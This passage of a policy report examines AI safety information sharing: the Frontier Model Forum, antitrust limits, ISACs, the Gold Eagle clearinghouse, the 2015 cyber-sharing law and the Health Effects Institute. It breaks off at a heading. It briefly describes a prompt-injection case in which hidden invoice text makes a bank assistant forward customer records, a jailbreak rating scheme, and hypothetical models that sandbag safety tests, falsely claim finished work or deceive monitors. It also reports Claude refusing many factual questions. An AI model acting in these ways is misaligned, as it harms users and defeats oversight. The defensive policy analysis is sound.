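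Sharing should help here, because a copier blocked by one company can move to another, and may use the same payment details or pattern of questions. There is also a safety reason to prevent copying, since a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. But members also have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals from copying their products. This cooperation and Anthropic's offer of its nuclear classifier method through the Forum provide little evidence about whether members would share a finding that made one of them look bad.

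### Published methods and joint tests

The Forum has published much more about how to test models than about what tests have found. Its technical reports cover assessing dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, building safeguards and using outside assessors. The Forum describes its report on capability assessments as a "snapshot of current practices." The report is useful to a new developer or a regulator, but the practices it describes may not be the ones companies should follow.

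A March 2025 brief from the Forum sorts information from biological safety tests into what companies should tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private. Britain's institute also holds back biological results, but through the Forum, companies are proposing how much the public should learn about their own models.

In the fall of 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover, then combine the scores into a rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the framework to CVSS,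 the scale security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

A common scale would have been useful during the export control dispute of June 2026, because outsiders had no agreed way to rate the severity of the reported flaw in Anthropic's safeguards. But a company in that position would also benefit from a scale on which its flaw counted as minor. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. It is taking public comments until December 21.

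The Forum has apparently not published any joint test of its members' models, though OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that rivals can run one. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and that August both published the results themselves rather than through the Forum. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

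### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal in themselves and don't consider arguments that the results were good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason," weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The government can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

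A safety motive is a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent courts from excusing an agreement between AI companies on the grounds that it makes AI safer.

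Rivals have ended up in court before after working together on a public danger. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint program on smog control to avoid competing over the equipment and had delayed its introduction. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegations.

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) thinks that a bare agreement to restrain AI innovation is unlikely to work. He argues that profit-maximizing companies would choose the most profitable pace, which is not necessarily the best one for everyone else. He is more hopeful about safety standards. Courts usually accept a reasonable standard, and members of a standards body may agree not to release a product the body has identified as unsafe.

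The wording of an agreement between developers could matter a great deal. If they agreed not to release any model until it passed a certain biological safety test, a company with a safe model could go ahead, whereas an agreement not to release any model before March would hold back even the safest one. The agreement on a date looks much more like a cartel, even though the practical delay might be the same.

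### What registration gives a joint venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It extended a 1984 law and covers activities such as experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. If someone challenges a qualifying joint venture, the court must apply the rule of reason and can't treat it as illegal in itself.

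A venture gets further protection if it registers by telling the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing its agreement, who its members are and what they plan to do. If the members later lose a lawsuit over something within that description, they pay the plaintiffs' actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages. Registration doesn't prevent a lawsuit or stop a judge from ordering the companies to end the venture.

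The Act doesn't protect exchanges between competitors about prices, sales or costs that their research doesn't require. It also doesn't protect agreements to restrict the sale of products that they developed separately, and it generally doesn't protect promises to stay out of other research.

If engineers from Google and OpenAI met to compare jailbreaks and test a way to block them, the Act could cover that work. It wouldn't cover an agreement between the companies to hold back their next models until spring. That agreement wouldn't automatically be illegal, but the companies would face the ordinary law and the risk of triple damages. An agreement to pause training would probably have the same problem.

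Since 2004 the Act has also protected standards bodies, but only if their process is open, balances the interests of those affected and allows appeals. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part. A body with only AI developers on its board would have trouble showing that it balances interests. The Forum says in its February update that its sharing system complies with antitrust law, but it doesn't mention registering under the Act.

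### Requests for an exemption

The legal risk became more concrete in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down and wrote that some of the necessary safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow improvements to competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements. The complaint cited Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

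The alleged slowdown is quite different from sharing jailbreaks, but the lawsuit may make companies' lawyers more cautious about any meeting with competitors. It also gives executives a reason not to ask publicly whether a plan is legal.

The government has not been sympathetic to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar view from the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

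Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert stressed that the answers would have to come promptly. In AI, a reply that took six months might concern a model the company had already replaced.

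An antitrust exemption only for sharing information about threats would be much easier to defend, because it wouldn't let companies keep products off the market. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) described a bipartisan bill along these lines by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff from July 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill.

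Companies may not need even this. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate work on AI security. Legal uncertainty alone can stop useful sharing, since a cautious lawyer may advise a company not to disclose a flaw that it could lawfully disclose.

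### SEMATECH

In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers formed a consortium, SEMATECH, to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The Defense Department paid about half of its costs, roughly $100 million a year, until 1996. The members registered it under the 1984 research law.

SEMATECH's members soon found that they didn't want to show each other their best manufacturing methods, so the consortium concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought from outside suppliers. The American chip industry recovered, though economists disagree about how much credit SEMATECH deserves. Similarly, the Forum's members can readily cooperate against hackers and copiers who threaten all of them, but each has reasons to keep quiet about what its own next model can do.

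Public funding also led Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, to examine SEMATECH and publish reports on its progress. Members' fees fund the Forum, so no public auditor has the same reason to examine it.

### Whether the Forum can judge its members

The companies that fund the Forum also help write the methods others may use to judge them. These methods are voluntary but could still matter. Legislators may start with the Forum's reports when defining responsible testing, and a developer could cite those reports in court to show that it followed normal industry practice.

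The Forum says its closeness to the companies is a strength because it can draw on their technical and operational expertise. It also consults outside biosafety experts and pays for outside research. Its director, Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that he joined because the public and policymakers would need "trusted and credible channels" for information from the industry (Meserole, 2026).

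Developers know things that nobody else knows, which is a reason to include them but doesn't justify leaving everyone else off the board. They see how millions of people try to misuse their models, and they know which training methods are about to change what a model can do. An outsider who wrote a testing standard without them might choose a test that the next model would make obsolete. Airlines likewise know their own flights best, yet they shared control of ASIAS studies with government and labor unions.

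Even a body with broader membership than the Forum can fall under an industry's control. In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used building code. They recruited 230 people to join the fire safety association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to them. In that case there was at least a vote, so the makers of plastic pipe knew they had lost. If the Forum's members quietly decided not to write a standard that would embarrass one of them, outsiders would have nothing to challenge.

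The Forum appears never to have published a finding that a named member's model or safety practices fell short. The closest thing to an unwelcome result came from research it helped fund. The AI Safety Fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, for which SecureBio's team wrote 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. The Forum's founders and several philanthropists support the fund, which the Forum has managed since 2025. In April 2025 the test's developers reported that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of the expert virologists they tested.

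That finding was uncomfortable for OpenAI, which had helped pay for the fund. It was also good for the public, and developers such as Anthropic now use the test. But outside researchers produced the result, and six competitors didn't have to agree on it. The grants are therefore better evidence of independence than the Forum's own reports. By late 2025 the grants totaled more than $10 million, several times the Forum's annual revenue.

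Three of the Forum's founders now want a body with more power. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organization (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and answers to a federal regulator. However, they plan to start without government oversight, after failing to get the federal role they first wanted.

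李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reported that the first assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the new body could shut competitors out of writing the standards. One person who had worked with the Forum was also skeptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting up another organization.

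## Information-sharing centers for AI

The Frontier Model Forum's members can warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but the hospitals and banks that use their models don't get those warnings. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) serve organizations like these. An ISAC shares what tests or attacks have already shown but does no testing itself, so it can't warn about a danger that its members haven't noticed or have kept to themselves. The Trump administration called for an AI ISAC in July 2025 but apparently hasn't opened one. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse that does part of the same job.

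### How a report becomes an alert

Suppose a bank discovers that instructions hidden in emailed invoices make its AI assistant forward customer records to an outside address. The bank's security staff send their ISAC the address, the hidden text and a description of the trick. Analysts at the center check the report and look for similar ones from other members. They remove anything that would identify the bank, then send out an alert labeled with how widely recipients may share it. Part of the alert can go directly from machine to machine, so another bank's email filter may block the address before anyone there reads the alert.

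The government exchanges warnings with companies through a similar system called Automated Indicator Sharing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the system mostly sends out technical signs of an attack that federal agencies have supplied, some of which come from classified operations. Companies can submit their own directly or through their industry's sharing body.

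Removing a member's name from an alert works well when the member is a victim, because other banks can block the address without knowing who was robbed. It works less well for a flaw in an AI model. A hospital can't do much with a warning that an unnamed AI assistant leaks patient records, so the alert has to name the product. If the developer reported the flaw, naming the product also identifies the developer. AI developers would therefore benefit much less from the anonymity that encourages banks to share and lets carmakers study their braking systems together.

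### Where the model came from

President Clinton called for such a center in a May 1998 directive on protecting critical infrastructure. Private companies owned most of the country's power, telephone and banking networks, and the government couldn't see attacks on those networks unless the companies reported them. The directive described a single center for the private sector, modeled partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left the design to industry.

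Industries chose to set up separate information-sharing centers. Financial companies opened the first in 1999, and others followed in fields such as electricity, water and health care. Finance was a good place to start because competing banks lose money to the same thieves, and a bank gives away very little by warning the others about a fraud.

The effect of these centers is hard to measure because an attack prevented by a warning usually leaves no record. By their own account, their reputation has improved. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which the technology industry's center (IT-ISAC) wrote in response to the AI proposal, says that people once thought ISACs ineffective and now want to create one whenever they see a gap.

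### The planned AI center

The administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's testing center and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. It would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses.

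The plan was still a draft six months later. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported in February 2026 that "a pre-decisional memo" was under discussion, according to Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Andersen told reporters that he knew of no timeline. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to get the design right so that companies wouldn't later set up a parallel group. By then the Frontier Model Forum's members had been sharing warnings under their own agreement for almost a year. Apparently no one has announced since February that the AI-ISAC has opened.

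IT-ISAC thinks a separate ISAC for AI is unnecessary. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that there is no separate ISAC for phishing. Its members already discuss AI threats in their committees, and the sector centers exchange information through a national council. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats through these centers.

This argument is convincing for attacks in which AI only makes an old method easier. A bank defends itself against a fraudulent email in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for flaws in the models themselves. Analysts at a water or health care center know their members' equipment, but they may not be able to judge whether a trick that hijacks one developer's agent would work on another's. IT-ISAC could recruit people with that expertise, but it has a stake in whether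 a new center is created, because the center would compete with it for members and attention.

Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cyber coordinator, was less sure. He told CyberScoop, in *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, that phishing with AI may turn out to be just phishing, or may differ in some fundamental way.

The AI industry also has no official place in the system that other ISACs belong to. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report from August that urged the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would give developers access to more federal services and one agency to deal with, but it wouldn't by itself create an information-sharing center or make anyone join one.

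### Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in June 2026, in the same executive order that created the classified testing framework. The White House launched it on July 14. The Treasury Department manages it with CISA and the Defense Department, and companies take part voluntarily.

Gold Eagle mainly deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, such as an operating system or the program that controls a pump. Flaws in AI models make up a much smaller part of its work, if any. Models can now scan huge amounts of code, and software maintainers are receiving far more reports than they can handle. Many reports are duplicates, and some describe flaws that don't exist.

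Reports go to VINCE, a platform that belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC. The platform uses automation and AI to analyze and rank them. The most important go to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts may contact the software's maker and arrange a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. CISA describes the new capability as a way to receive reports, check them and remove duplicates at scale. A company under attack should still report the attack separately, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

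National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the participants include developers of open AI models, but didn't name them (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). By including them, Gold Eagle is broader than the testing framework, which reportedly covers only closed models. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and noted that the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

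At the launch, White House officials said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports and ranking patches. They have apparently never published how many reports it has received or how many flaws anyone has fixed as a result. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the platform has made software safer. Katie Moussouris, a veteran of vulnerability disclosure, urged the government to record a baseline at the start so that people could later tell whether the effort had helped.

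She made that comment in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), which surveyed expert opinion a month after the launch. Most experts thought the clearinghouse could be somewhat useful. They liked the idea of telling hospitals and utilities which flaws to fix first, since the government knows what foreign hackers are after. They expected less from its efforts to check reports, because companies had already become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

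The number of analysts may be the main limit. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center couldn't afford enough of them, so reports could wait weeks or months. Such a delay is dangerous when attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Better software can sort the reports faster, but someone still has to persuade a volunteer programmer or a reluctant company to write the patch.

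The platform could also become a target, since a hacker who broke into it would find many unpatched flaws in one place. In December, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported on a congressional hearing that followed the breach of a Treasury system. It isn't clear that the breach was related to Gold Eagle, whose reports go to Carnegie Mellon's platform, but it won't reassure companies deciding whether to report their flaws to the government.

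Critics also question why the Treasury is in charge. Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws, which gives the department some connection to the work. But software makers and researchers have dealt with the CERT Coordination Center for decades and have working relationships with CISA. Alex Stamos, the security chief at an AI coding company, would prefer that the government rebuild CISA and thinks private companies are handling the problem well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have launched their own projects.

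Under a long-standing policy, the institute's CERT Coordination Center normally makes a flaw public 45 days after receiving the report, even if the maker hasn't fixed it, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring it. None of the arrangements for testing frontier models seems to include a similar deadline. The administration hasn't said publicly whether the policy applies to everything that reaches VINCE through Gold Eagle, and it could easily argue for longer secrecy where a flaw affects national security.

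### What the 2015 law protects

Companies that share warnings rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People often call it CISA 2015, which invites confusion with the agency. The Act covers sharing between companies as well as with the government, and it gives several protections:

- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving a "cyber threat indicator" in the way the Act allows, or for monitoring its own systems.
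- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law. They still may not fix prices or divide up markets.
- **Disclosure.** Information that a company shares with the government under the Act is exempt from FOIA and from state disclosure laws. Sharing it also doesn't cost the company its trade secrets or its legal privileges.
- **Regulators.** Agencies may not use the information to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities, though it can inform new rules on cybersecurity.

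In return, a company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no violations of this rule.

The protection against lawsuits covers the act of sharing information about a flaw, but not the flaw itself. If a bank reported a flaw in its systems, didn't fix it and lost its customers' savings, the customers could still sue over the failure to fix it, and their lawyers could demand the bank's records. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, points out that the Act creates no duty to act on a warning. But the Act doesn't cancel duties that a company has under other laws.

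Lawyers' summaries of the Act also differ on whether the liability protection covers defensive measures, for example when a hospital installs a patch after a warning and the patch shuts down its equipment. The Wiley Rein alert says that deploying such measures is covered, while WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) says that operating them is not. The Act's wording supports WilmerHale's reading, because the liability section mentions only monitoring, sharing and receiving.

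A company's protection from lawsuits also depends on where it sends its report. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the strongest protection applies to information sent through designated Homeland Security channels. Gold Eagle is a Treasury program, and its reports go to VINCE, a university-run platform. But VINCE is also the main tool for disclosing flaws at CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, so a report there may well qualify. The Wiley Rein alert still advises companies to check, and suggests that a contract with the government might fill any gap.

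In July, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that sending flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Act limits what the regulator can do with a protected report, but a bank's lawyers might not want to rely on that limit. Airlines had a similar worry about the FAA, so the agency kept their data from its inspectors.

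### A law on short extensions

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended in late September 2025, and has since mostly extended it a few months at a time. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) dates the lapses to October 1 to November 12, 2025, and January 31 to February 3, 2026. The February renewal lasted until September 30, 2026, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to December 11. In early December the Act was still in force, but it would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

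Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the Act itself, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the committee's leading Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the law with the agency that has the same initials. Senior cyber officials in the administration want a simple extension.

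Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defense bill. The House version of the bill would do so, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The groups argued that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders have to share information just as fast, and that defenders need legal certainty to do so.

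The lapses seem to have done less damage than the groups' letter might suggest. Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. Companies that already trust each other may have kept sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. That would be a bigger problem for AI than for banking, since an AI-ISAC would be new and would be asking cautious companies to join.

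### Whether a deceptive model is a cyber threat

The Act protects reports only if they contain cyber threat indicators or defensive measures. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm from an attack. The underlying threat must be an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or its data. Congress wrote these definitions before generative AI, and the Act doesn't mention AI.

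Some reports about AI easily fit the definition. Government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using, and these are ordinary security vulnerabilities. An agent that breaks into another company's network probably fits too, because the definition requires an unauthorized effort against a system but doesn't require a human to have ordered it.

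A report that a model lies is much harder to fit. Suppose a developer finds that its model deliberately does badly on safety tests, or tells users that it has finished work it never did. The model hasn't attacked any system or data, but the developer could argue that a vulnerability includes any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control, and that a model that deceives its monitors has one. That argument is reasonable for an agent with access to a company's servers but weak for a chatbot that gives patients false information about their medicines.

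The Act probably does not cover reports about biological weapons either. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a virus defeats a safeguard meant to protect people, while the Act is about protecting computers and data. It is uncertain whether the Act covers even the copying of a model through mass questioning. The Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and a copier who pays for ordinary accounts might claim that this is all they did.

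Developers can still share all of this, but they would have to rely on ordinary law, including the FOIA exemption for confidential business information, and their antitrust position would be less certain. Several of the findings that safety testers care about most therefore have the least protection. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by Congress's auditors, experts called insufficient data sharing a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, they also told GAO that worries about liability were a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily.

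Congress could widen the definition. Daniel thinks there is a good argument that the current wording covers much of what AI needs, but he would "absolutely" add terms for things like copying attacks. He favors renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while Congress works on an update. Lawfare (2025) also preferred a simple renewal, arguing that time was short.

Under a wider definition, a report that a popular model deceives its users could count as an indicator. Nobody could then get the government's copy under FOIA, and regulators could do less with it. The public loses little when the government keeps a malicious web address secret, but it has a real interest in knowing about such deception. Congress could reduce the problem by protecting the technical details while requiring developers to publicly disclose that the incident happened.

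### A forum without a shield

Companies and officials also need somewhere to discuss what the warnings mean. From 2006 they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security exempted from the law that normally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public. The department abolished the council in March 2025.

ANCHOR-CI replaced the old council in 2026. While CISA was still designing it, Andersen said that it would allow working groups on particular topics and include companies that had no clear place in the council. AI developers would be obvious candidates. But ANCHOR-CI reportedly has no liability shield of its own. The 2015 Act, if in force at the time, might protect a developer that described a hijacked agent at a meeting, but there might be no protection for describing a deceptive model. In that case, the developer's lawyers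 would probably tell it to say as little as possible.

### When federal support disappears

An ISAC that depends on federal money can lose it, as the one for state and local governments did. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs that center, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which for years gave towns, schools and public hospitals free warnings and security services. CISA cut the MS-ISAC's funding in March 2025 and ended the agreement that September, on the same day the 2015 Act first expired. The center survived by charging for membership.

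Fees are reasonable for a large state, but many local governments have fewer than five people working on cybersecurity. The governments that can least afford fees often most need someone else to watch for threats. When a small town drops out, the center also loses whatever that town would have reported.

In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Participants, including MS-ISAC, will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. This could be very useful to a town with two security staff. The partnership might also make MS-ISAC slower to warn its members about a flaw in an OpenAI product, although there is no evidence of that.

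Industry-funded centers are safer from federal budget cuts, but they still need information from the government. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, is sending out fewer alerts, and that NIST now adds explanations to only some of the software flaws in its public database. He blamed both changes on a lack of staff and money. The White House also left CISA out of its new AI task force, and experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

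An AI-ISAC could operate without federal money, since a few of its likely members are among the richest companies in the world. But if those companies paid for everything, they would also have the most influence over which warnings went out. A fee that rose steeply with a member's size would let small hospitals and utilities join cheaply, and giving those users board seats would keep developers from deciding alone when to tell them about a flaw.

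## The Health Effects Institute and the evidence on public trust

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a Boston nonprofit that funds research on how air pollution affects people's health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry founded it in 1980, and for most of its history each has paid about half the cost of its main research program. Each had reason to doubt studies that the other paid for, so they wanted research that both would accept. The institute's record of more than 45 years is evidence of how far that is possible.

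### Money from both sides

The Health Effects Institute's directors work for neither sponsor. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* lists a board made up mostly of senior or retired academics in medicine, public health and engineering. Its chair, Richard Meserve, is a lawyer who once headed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One director also chairs the board of a large motorists' club, which has some interest in cars but doesn't make them. The first chair, who served until 2001, was Archibald Cox. It would have been hard to accuse him of serving government or industry, because he was the special prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired for pursuing the Watergate tapes.

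University scientists do most of the research that HEI funds. According to the federal grant record on HigherGov, the institute invites proposals about once a year and expects to fund four to eight studies each time. Outside experts score the proposals, a research committee chooses among them, and the board approves the choice after checking how the committee made it. The research committee then oversees the work.

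A separate review committee judges the finished study. The separation matters because people who chose a project and supervised it for years will want it to succeed. The reviewers write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the study. In 2025, all the members of both committees came from universities, and nobody sat on both.

HEI publishes a report on every study it funds, so neither sponsor can decide whether to publish after seeing the result. The American AI testing center never had such a rule, even before officials halted its public reports.

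Sponsors influence which questions the Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies, because it consults them on its five-year research plan. A sponsor could argue for leaving out a subject it feared. HEI's conflict-of-interest policy also allows employees of sponsoring companies to sit on groups that advise it on new technologies and fuels, though these groups have no part in choosing or reviewing studies. HEI takes no positions on policy, which makes it easier for both government and industry to keep funding it.

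Equal funding works well for the Health Effects Institute partly because its sponsors want different things. A finding that exhaust is more harmful than people thought helps the EPA defend a strict rule and costs the carmakers money, while a reassuring finding weakens the EPA's case and saves them money. If a finding angers one sponsor, the other has a reason to defend the institute. That balance would be harder to achieve in AI, where the White House and the developer may both hope for a favorable result, so sharing the cost between them would not provide the same protection.

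HEI also has an easier subject in one respect. It studies pollutants and types of engine, so unfavorable findings usually affect the whole industry, as with the carmakers' pooled crash data. A finding about fine particles doesn't give buyers a reason to avoid Ford in particular. A test of a frontier model, however, nearly always concerns one company's product.

### Two studies and a demand for the data

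HEI's hardest test concerned fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across, come largely from burning fuel and can travel deep into the lungs. In 1993 Harvard researchers published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults in the Northeast and Midwest for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences between residents, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Two years later a much larger study, using American Cancer Society (ACS) records on 552,138 adults, found that the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted of 50 cities than in the least polluted.

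In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles. It expected the limits to prevent 15,000 early deaths a year, according to *Prevailing winds*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The school also reports that power, steel, car and other companies spent heavily to defeat the rules and discredit the science behind them. This account is believable, although the school is not neutral about its own study.

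Some of the criticism was reasonable. People in dirty cities may smoke more or exercise less than people in clean ones, and if the researchers hadn't fully allowed for this, they would have blamed pollution for deaths that had other causes. They also had only a few years of pollution measurements, though the damage might build up over decades. The obvious way to settle these doubts was to let other scientists analyze the raw data, and some members of Congress and industry insisted that the public had a right to data it had paid for.

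But the data included the health histories of people whom the researchers had promised confidentiality. According to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*, critics attacked the researchers for refusing to give these records to industry lawyers, and the EPA negotiated a compromise under which HEI would examine them instead. In April 1997 a Harvard dean wrote to HEI's president, asking for an independent reanalysis and offering full access to the data. The cancer society made a similar request soon after.

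HEI was in an awkward position because it got half of its money from the agency whose rule depended on the two studies and the other half from an industry that was fighting the rule.

### How outsiders worked with confidential records

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute's board appointed a panel of nine scientists to oversee the project. The board excluded anyone who had worked on either study. It didn't automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the EPA's rule, but it considered what they had said and how they had said it. This was sensible, because a panel of people with no opinions would probably have known little about the subject.

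Thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied to do the work. The panel screened them for ties to Harvard, close collaboration with the original researchers, authorship of the EPA's own review of the science, and research meant to support one side of the dispute. It chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. HEI also held a competition to choose a separate team to audit the original records.

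Critics had a say in the plan before anyone knew the results. In June 1997, about 75 people, including the original researchers and some of their critics, attended a workshop on what the new team should check. An advisory board with members from industry, government, universities and nongovernmental groups commented on the plan, and HEI presented it for public comment in April 1998. This would have made it hard for a critic who disliked the outcome to claim that the team had picked only tests the studies would pass.

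A March 1998 memorandum of understanding set the terms of access. The original researchers and their institutions kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team owned the new analyses and datasets it produced, except for any original data they contained. HEI could obtain the new material and show it to its reviewers, but nobody could pass on the original records without the original researchers' written consent. The team had to work on a secure, dedicated computer system and return or dispose of the records at the end. HEI then put the memorandum into its contracts with both groups of researchers, which made it more binding than most memoranda in AI testing.

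The original researchers answered questions and explained their methods, but they took no part in the new analysis and couldn't veto its results. They could write a response, which HEI printed in the same volume.

Most of this could work for a disputed AI test. Suppose a government institute finds that a model gives serious help with nerve agents, and the developer says the testers misjudged the model's answers. Neither side could publish the questions. But a new team with security clearances could mark the answers again on a secure system and report whether it agreed with the institute, without revealing the questions or answers. Both sides could comment on the plan beforehand and on the result afterwards.

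Speed would be the main problem. HEI published the reanalysis in July 2000, more than three years after Harvard asked for it, even though HEI had already used a similar procedure to recheck studies of pollution and daily deaths. An AI team would need its members, clearances and contract terms in place before a dispute began.

### What the new team found

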